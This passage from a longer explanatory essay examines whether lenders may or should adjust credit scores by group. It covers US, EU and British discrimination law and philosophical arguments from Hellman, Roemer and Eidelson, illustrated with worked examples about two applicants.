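The National Urban League and an association of community development groups filed the second lawsuit in Massachusetts on 29 October. They also object to the limits on special purpose programmes and to a weaker ban on discouraging people from applying, according to their lawyers' announcement, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

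Even if both lawsuits fail, many lenders will still face disparate impact claims. The Supreme Court has allowed such claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages and other home loans. Applicants for credit cards, car loans and personal loans may be able to bring them under state law. The NCLC names California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong laws, and New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that the state's law still applies.

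In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company. Earnest's model had scored applicants partly by the average default rate at their college, which the attorney general said harmed black and Hispanic applicants. Like centring, this method uses a group average to score a person, but it lowers the person's score if their group has a worse record. The college average doesn't include race, so such a claim is difficult without a disparate impact law.

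### How the new rule changes lenders' incentives

The *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* argues, as the Justice Department did about employment, that fear of disparate impact claims pushes businesses towards racial balancing. That fear helped bring about the race-norming of the GATB. Regulation B already banned lenders from responding by centring their scores, but they could lawfully choose different features or look for an equally accurate model with a smaller gap between groups.

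The new rule therefore keeps the ban on centring but weakens the incentive to use these alternatives. A lender can still gain by replacing a feature that underrates good customers. But if two models are equally profitable, federal lending law no longer gives the lender a reason to choose the one with the smaller gap.

That choice may even carry a new risk, because the commentary's exception covers proxies meant to help a group as well as those meant to harm it. If a lender adds a feature only because it raises women's scores, a man who is refused a loan could call the feature a proxy for sex. The lender would have a much better defence if it could show that the feature made predictions more accurate for everyone.

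A lender might still keep checking its models. Applicants generally have five years to sue under the Act, and a court might reject the CFPB's reading of it within that time. A national lender also has to comply with the laws of the stricter states.

Regulation B still protects applicants against some measurement errors without considering their group. A lender must consider the history of accounts an applicant shares with a spouse. If the applicant asks, the lender must also consider an account in the name of a spouse or former spouse, as long as the applicant can show that the account reflects the applicant's own creditworthiness. A woman who managed her household's debts for 20 years may have almost no credit history in her own name, and these rules let her fill the gap with actual records. A lender also may not discount someone's income just because it comes from part-time work.

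### Direct and indirect discrimination in Europe

European Union law bans discrimination by race or sex in services offered to the public, including loans. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse than another person in a comparable situation because of race or sex. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

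Centring scores by sex is direct discrimination against the people who lose points. Using the raw scores may be indirect discrimination if they put one sex at a disadvantage, but the lender can justify them by showing that they predict default and that a less harmful method would not work.

EU law also allows positive action, which means measures to prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to race or sex. The directives on services give this power to member states, so a lender would need support in national law. In employment cases, the EU's Court of Justice has rejected automatic preferences. In *Kalanke* (1995), it ruled against a German rule that always preferred a woman over an equally qualified man where women were under-represented. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar rule because the employer could still choose a man for reasons specific to him. A formula that adds the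 same number of points to every woman's score cannot take such reasons into account.

### Sex and statistics in two European cases

The Court of Justice considered the use of accurate group averages in *Test-Achats* (2011). A 2004 directive banned sex differences in insurance prices but let countries keep them if accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. A Belgian consumer group challenged Belgium's use of this exemption, and the Court struck down the exemption with effect from 21 December 2012.

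The governments' side had questioned whether men and women were in comparable situations if their risks differed. The Court answered that the directive was based on the premise that they were, and that an exemption with no time limit contradicted its aim of equal treatment. A lender that wanted to centre scores would face a similar problem, because it would have to argue that the score underrates women and that a woman and a man who both score 660 are therefore not in comparable situations.

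*Test-Achats* doesn't stop insurers from using features that correlate with sex, as long as a feature isn't merely a stand-in for sex. The European Commission's guidelines on the ruling give engine size as an example. An insurer can charge more for a powerful car because the engine affects the risk, even if men drive more powerful cars on average.

A Finnish tribunal applied similar principles to credit scoring in 2018. The lender Svea Ekonomi had refused credit to a man who wanted to buy building materials online. It scored him using statistics about people of the same sex, age, native language and area, without examining his own income or finances. He had no record of missed payments. The tribunal found that he would have got the credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker, and ruled that this was direct discrimination. It ordered the lender to stop using the method, with a €100,000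 penalty if it didn't.

Svea Ekonomi marked people down for belonging to groups with worse payment records, which is the opposite of centring. But the reason for the ruling applies to centring too. Under either method, a lender can reach different decisions about two people with the same finances because they belong to different groups.

### Using sensitive data to find bias

The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. As adopted in 2024, Article 10(5) lets providers of high-risk systems process special categories of personal data, including ethnic origin and religion, when this is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, such as synthetic records, wouldn't be enough. They must also restrict access to the data, not share it with other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

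This provision lets a developer handle the data, but it doesn't authorise different treatment of applicants. A lender could use the data to find out whether a feature works badly for an ethnic minority and then change the feature for everyone. Sex isn't one of the special categories, so a lender can test its scores for bias against women under ordinary data protection rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the permission beyond high-risk systems, but this would matter little for credit scores, which the Act already classes as high-risk.

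The EU's Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 governs the lending decision itself. National laws based on it had to apply from 20 November 2026. The directive bans discrimination in the conditions for getting credit on grounds that include sex, ethnic origin, language and age, but allows different conditions that are "duly justified by objective criteria". It also bans the use of special categories of data, such as ethnic origin, in creditworthiness assessments. Lenders therefore may not use an applicant's ethnic origin to score them, even though European developers may use data on ethnic origin to repair a model.

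### British law

Good intentions don't excuse direct discrimination in Britain. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council let people swim free once they reached state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. Mr James and his wife were both 61, but only he had to pay. The House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled that this was unlawful, even though the council aimed to help pensioners, because he would have got in free if he had been a woman.

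For a similar reason, the High Court in Northern Ireland ruled in 1988 that ranking boys and girls separately in the school selection test unlawfully discriminated against girls. The expectation that boys would catch up later didn't make the practice lawful.

Since then, Britain has given organisations more room for positive action than EU law gives lenders. Under the Equality Act 2010, which doesn't apply in Northern Ireland, an organisation may take proportionate steps to help a group overcome a disadvantage connected to a protected trait. Applying this rule in 2020, the Supreme Court accepted that a London housing charity's policy of letting its homes only to Orthodox Jews was a proportionate response to the community's particular housing needs. A British lender could try the same defence for a loan programme for women, but it would have to show that the programme was proportionate.

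### A feature that underrates women

Suppose a lender takes 5 points off an applicant's score for each year out of work in the past decade. Its repayment records show that years of unemployment predict default, but years spent caring for family don't. Women average four more years of caring than men, so the deduction understates their creditworthiness by an average of 20 points relative to men.

| What the lender does | American federal law | EU law | British law |
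|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 20 points to every woman's score | Unlawful | Direct discrimination, unless national law provides a valid positive action exception | Direct discrimination, unless it is proportionate positive action |
| Uses a separate scorecard for women | Unlawful | Same as above | Same as above |
| Stops deducting points for caring, for everyone | Lawful if the purpose is accuracy | Lawful | Lawful |
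| Keeps the deduction | Allowed under the 2026 rule, but open to challenge for home loans | Probably indirect discrimination | Probably indirect discrimination |

Adding 20 points to every woman's score would also be less accurate than asking every applicant why they were out of work and deducting points only for unemployment. The extra points would overrate women who never took time off and would not help men who did.

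Because this better method exists, a European lender would struggle to show that the old deduction was necessary. A British lender would also struggle to defend extra points for women as proportionate. American federal law allows the lender to fix the feature, but outside home loans the 2026 rule doesn't require it, though some states might require it.

The case is harder if the lender knows that the score underrates women but can't find out why. American federal law would prevent the lender from adding the missing points to women's scores, even with perfect evidence of the error. EU law would probably forbid this too, but the lender would still have to show that it needed to keep using the feature. A British lender would have a better argument for positive action, because it could no longer fix the problem with a rule that was the same for everyone.

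## The moral arguments for and against group-specific scoring

A lender may raise one group's scores to make them more accurate or to compensate for a disadvantage. People often treat these aims as one, but they require different evidence. The accuracy argument works only if the scores understate how well the group's members repay, while the compensation argument can work even if every score is accurate.

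Suppose a lender's cutoff is 680. Ben has a raw score of 660 and his group averages 640, so centring raises his score to 690. Clara has a raw score of 690 and belongs to Ana's group, which averages 700, so centring lowers her score to 660. Centring would therefore lead the lender to approve Ben instead of Clara.

In the earlier measurement model, Clara's best estimate is about 694. Ben's is about 713 if the whole 60-point gap is measurement error and about 653 if it is all real. Ben is a better risk than Clara only if less than about 19 of the 60 points are real. Anyone who defends group-specific scoring on grounds of accuracy therefore needs evidence of measurement error, and can justify adding back only the points lost to that error.

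Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, similarly distinguishes injustice that makes data inaccurate from injustice that changes the facts themselves. An example of the first is sexist managers underrating women who work equally well, and an example of the second is a badly funded school leaving its pupils with fewer skills. Better data would correct only the first kind. The committee that reviewed the American employment test defended adjusting the scores partly as redress.

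### Assuming that the groups are equal

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, separate the trait a decision depends on, which nobody can observe directly, from the data that stand in for it. With that distinction, the accuracy argument for centring becomes:

1. The groups are equal in the trait.
2. Their recorded scores differ.
3. The difference must therefore come from measurement, so the lender should remove it.

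Friedler and colleagues call the opening premise "we're all equal" and the rival assumption "what you see is what you get". *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) states both formally, with Y′ as the true trait, Y as the recorded trait and Z as the person's group. The equality assumption is that Y′ is independent of Z, and the rival is that Y′ = Y. Both are false if only half of the recorded gap between groups is real.

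The argument's weakness is that it assumes its main premise. In credit, that premise is that the groups are equally creditworthy, and the repayment records described earlier are evidence against it unless they contain large errors.

A supporter of group-specific scoring can reply that the score should measure a different trait. Friedler and colleagues point out that a college has to decide which qualities it wants and when in a person's life to measure them. Two groups with equal potential at birth could be unequally prepared at 18. This reply may work for a college looking for potential, but not for a lender trying to predict repayment.

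Individual fairness means treating similar people similarly, and the same assumptions affect who counts as similar. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) argues that the important disagreement is over how far the data reflect injustice, not over whether to be fair to individuals or to groups. Centring treats Ben the same as someone in Clara's group with a score of 720. The two are alike if Ben's score is 60 points too low, but not if his score is right.

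### Effort as rank within a group

John Roemer, a Yale political theorist and economist, offers an argument that doesn't need the groups to be equal. Roemer (2002), in *Equality of opportunity*, divides the causes of success into effort and circumstances, such as family background, for which society doesn't hold people responsible. People with the same circumstances form a type. Applied to scores, the argument is:

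1. People should do better or worse than others only because of their effort.
2. The usual level of effort in a type depends on its circumstances, so no member is responsible for it.
3. A fair measure of effort is therefore a person's rank within their type.
4. People with the same rank in different types should get the same result.

In Roemer's example, effort is spread evenly between 1 and 2 in an advantaged type and between 0.25 and 1.25 in a disadvantaged type. An effort of 1.25 is at the top of the disadvantaged type but only at the 25th percentile of the advantaged one. Roemer (2024), in *Epistemological Issues in the Theory of Equality of Opportunity*, accepts the consequence that two people at the 60th percentile of their types have tried equally hard, even if one spent many more hours studying.

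If scores in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50, Ben is at about the 66th percentile of his group and Clara at the 42nd of hers. By Roemer's measure Ben has made more effort, even if the gap is real and he is more likely to default.

But a high rank can also come from luck, or from an advantage that the types leave out. Clara's score might be low for her group because she was ill, and Ben's might be high for his because his parents paid his bills. Roemer admits that the method doesn't separate luck from effort, and recommends measuring as many circumstances as possible. In his illustration, five circumstances divide a population of about a million into 128 types of about 8,000 people each. A lender that centres by race alone has only a few types.

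Roemer replies that social policy needs to be only approximately right. That standard is reasonable when a government divides a school budget between districts, because errors partly average out, but it is less reassuring for Clara, whose single application depends on the estimate.

Centring faces a harder problem because Roemer doesn't apply equal opportunity to every decision. He would use it alone for spending on early education, combine it with merit for admission to medical school, and use only merit for surgeons' qualifying exams, because a bad surgeon harms patients. A loan resembles the surgeons' exam in one respect, since its success depends on what the borrower can do now. Roemer's policies also give disadvantaged people resources that improve their results, such as better-funded schools, whereas centring raises Ben's score without making it easier for him to repay.

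### The duty not to compound injustice

Hellman's argument for redress concerns how people should treat victims of earlier wrongs. In one of her examples, employers have discriminated against a man called Darnell because he is black. He earns less as a result and now wants a loan to buy a house. The argument is:

1. Someone who treats a victim worse because of an injustice or its direct effects, and so deepens the harm, compounds that injustice.
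2. This is a moral reason against the action, though other reasons can outweigh it.
3. Discrimination has lowered Darnell's income and damaged his credit record.
4. The lender therefore has a moral reason not to refuse him on those grounds.

Changing the features may not help. Hellman imagines that the lender replaces income with credit history, health and marital status, but discrimination may have affected all of these too. Hellman thinks the lender needs only good evidence of the cause, not proof, although the reason is weaker when the injustice is less certain.

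This conclusion is much narrower than an argument for centring. It applies to victims of injustice rather than everyone in a group, and Hellman accepts that it may matter only for people who fall just short of the standard. Centring moves everyone in Ben's group by 60 points relative to Clara's, including people who have suffered little discrimination.

Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, doubts that compounding injustice is a separate wrong. He imagines a state that uses a personality test to decide which prisoners to release early. One prisoner does badly because he suffered abuse as a child, but the test would be just as useful in a world without child abuse. Eidelson thinks the state owes this prisoner what it owes anyone who is as badly off, as responsible for their situation and as dangerous. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Is there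 a duty not to compound injustice?*, similarly proposes replacing the duty not to compound injustice with a duty not to further harm people who are already unjustly worse off.

According to Eidelson, Hellman replies that using the effects of an injustice against its victim is wrong in itself, and that their intuitions may simply differ. Under Hellman's duty, a lender would ask why Ben's score is low. Under Lippert-Rasmussen's, it would ask how badly off he is and whether injustice made him so. The group's average score would not answer the lender's question under either duty.

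Eidelson's own argument fits group-based adjustment better. When inequality follows race, it encourages statistical discrimination, which gives people less reason to invest in their skills. Segregated neighbourhoods and social networks then concentrate the losses. Eidelson concludes that there is a moral reason to break up this pattern even if every decision that sustains it is accurate. Even a loan to a well-off member of the group could help do that. But the argument supports an adjustment only if it reduces the inequality, and it doesn't show that the adjustment should remove the whole gap between the groups' average scores.

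### The claim to be judged as an individual

Clara could object that people should be judged on what they themselves have done. She did nothing to raise her group's average, yet she lost 30 points because of it, so the lender has held other people's records against her. American judges have made related objections to racial classifications.

Taken literally, this claim would rule out all credit scores. If Clara pays a bill late, she loses points because other people who paid late went on to default. She can narrow the claim by saying that she chose to pay late but didn't choose her race.

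Eidelson (2020) develops this narrower idea. In his view, people are individuals in the morally important sense because they make choices that shape their lives and characters. Treating them as individuals means giving reasonable weight to relevant, available evidence of those choices. It doesn't require ignoring statistics or group membership.

Judging people by what they have done can require using race. Eidelson cites an experiment in which American academics were more likely to respond to white men who sought them out as mentors. The same record of working with mentors therefore tends to show more initiative in a student who isn't a white man. An admissions committee that ignores this will misjudge what both kinds of student have done.

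If Ben's score is low because his rent payments weren't recorded, a group adjustment can likewise make it reflect his own conduct more closely, though using his actual rent records would do this better. Eidelson also does not think that treating people differently by race is disrespectful in itself.

### The applicant whom centring turns away

Clara also has a more specific complaint. She met the lender's standard, is as likely to repay as before, and didn't cause Ben's disadvantage. Refusing her makes her bear the burden of someone else's wrong or of a faulty score.

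Supporters can answer that nobody is entitled to a particular cutoff. If Ben's score was too low, Clara was ahead of him only because of an error, and she has no right to keep that advantage. This is a good answer when there is only one job or university place, because giving it to Ben means refusing Clara.

The argument is less convincing for loans, since a lender can often approve both applicants. Suppose the scores in Clara's group are accurate and those in Ben's are 60 points too low. The lender could raise Ben's score by 60 points to 720 and leave Clara's at 690, and both would pass. Centring also subtracts 30 points from Clara's score, even though her score is accurate. Only a limit on total lending would justify refusing her.

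Redress doesn't require refusing Clara a loan either. A lender could lower the cutoff for Ben's group and accept the extra defaults, or a government could cover the losses. Either would spread the burden more widely instead of placing it on applicants like Clara who are closest to the cutoff.

### Race as a stand-in for disadvantage

A group average also hides differences in circumstances within the group. Suppose people who grew up poor average 610 and everyone else averages 710, whatever their race. If 10 percent of racial group A and 70 percent of racial group B grew up poor, A averages 700 and B averages 640. The table compares centring scores by race with centring them by childhood poverty.

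| Applicants | Average raw score | Centred by race | Centred by childhood poverty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, grew up poor | 610 | 580 | 670 |
| B, grew up poor | 610 | 640 | 670 |
| A, did not grow up poor | 710 | 680 | 670 |
| B, did not grow up poor | 710 | 740 | 670 |

Centring by race lowers poor members of A to 580 and raises well-off members of B to 740. If poverty is the disadvantage that needs redress, this takes points from some of the people who should receive them. In this example, centring by poverty also closes the racial gap, because poverty explains all of it.

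Roemer regards this as a dispute about which circumstances to count, not an objection to equal opportunity. He notes that American universities have often replaced race with social and economic disadvantage in admissions.

Supporters of using race can reply that discrimination also harms people who aren't poor. An employer may reject Darnell because of his name even if his parents were well off. The credit evidence gives this reply some support, since Bakker and colleagues traced well under half of the racial gap in delinquency to income and wealth. A lender that adjusted only for poverty would therefore probably leave much of the racial gap in place. But whatever causes the rest of the gap may not affect everyone in a group equally, so the evidence doesn't justify giving every member the same number of points.

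### Costs to the people an adjustment is meant to help

An adjustment can also harm its beneficiaries through stigma. If people know that a group faces a lower standard, they may discount the achievements of everyone in it, including those who would have passed anyway. Eidelson accepts that people can suffer psychologically if they believe they got an opportunity because of their race. He also cites a warning that promoting people into places where they are visibly less prepared than their peers can demoralise them and reinforce racist stereotypes.

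The risk of stigma is probably smaller for loans than for jobs, because colleagues and neighbours rarely see anyone's credit score. But lenders see who defaults, and if the gap between the groups is real, members of B will default more often than members of A with the same centred score. Lenders may then become more suspicious of everyone in B. Refusing loans can also feed stereotypes, by keeping people from buying homes or starting businesses. Eidelson raises stigma as a possible harm but doesn't measure it, so its size is uncertain.

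A loan can harm the person who receives it more than a job or a place on a course can. A worker who does badly in a job has still earned wages, but a borrower who defaults still owes the money. Credit differs from education only in degree, because a student who borrows to take a course and drops out is also left with debt.

*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018) models this harm. In the model, a bank chooses a cutoff for each group, and a borrower's credit score rises if they repay a loan and falls if they default. The paper compares lending rules by how they change a group's average score. One rule requires equal lending rates, which centring also produces when the groups' scores have the same spread and shape. The paper found that equal lending rates can raise a disadvantaged group's average score, but can lower it if they lead the bank to approve too many people who default.

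Suppose a repaid loan adds 75 points to a borrower's score and a default removes 150. The expected change for someone who repays with probability p is

75 × p − 150 × (1 − p)

This is positive only if p is above two thirds. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a good loan needs p to be at least 80 percent. The table shows what happens to B as the bank approves more of its members, starting with the safest.

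| Share of B approved | Repayment rate in the fifth of B just added | Average change in score across all of B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | +10.5 points |
| 40% | 70% | +12.0 points |
| 60% | 30% | −4.5 points |

A bank that cared only about profit would lend to 20 percent of group B. Lending to the next 20 percent would cost the bank money but help the group slightly. If the bank approved 60 percent of B to match group A's rate, B would end up worse off than if the bank had lent it nothing.

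About 16 percent of the newly approved borrowers in Meursault and colleagues' simulation defaulted, so with the same invented points, their scores would have risen by an average of 39. The danger that scores fall on average is greater among borrowers with lower scores, because more of them default.

*Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* (2019) follows the groups over time and finds that fair lending rules can bring them closer together, but its results depend largely on its assumptions about the populations and how they change. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) notes that the 2018 model requires the bank to know in advance how a decision will affect people. It proposes a method that learns this from earlier applicants' outcomes, such as how much they later saved. To use this method, a bank would have to track applicants' finances after its decisions.

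Ben might answer that he is an adult and can decide for himself whether to risk the debt. That reply is fair only if he knows the risk. A lender that uses centred scores could meet this condition by also giving him his predicted chance of default, calculated without assuming that the groups are equal.

### Deciding between Clara and Ben

If the lender can fund only one more loan, its choice between Clara and Ben depends on what caused the gap and which argument it accepts.

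| Cause of the 60-point gap | Better risk | Higher rank within group | Would refusing Ben compound an injustice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score understates everyone in B | Ben, 713 to 694 | Ben | Only if injustice caused the error |
| Past discrimination made B's members less able to repay | Clara, 694 to 653 | Ben | Yes, if it affected Ben |
| Bad luck, such as a factory closure, made them less able to repay | Clara, 694 to 653 | Ben | No, unless the duty also covers misfortune |

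If the gap is an error, the lender can choose Ben on accuracy alone. If the gap is real and past discrimination caused it, choosing Ben means passing over a safer borrower to redress that discrimination, so it matters whether the loan helps him. With the invented points above, if Ben had a 25 percent risk of default, the bank would expect to lose money on the loan, but his expected score would still rise. At 40 percent, he would still probably repay, but his expected score would fall by 15 points. A grant towards his purchase would help him without that risk.
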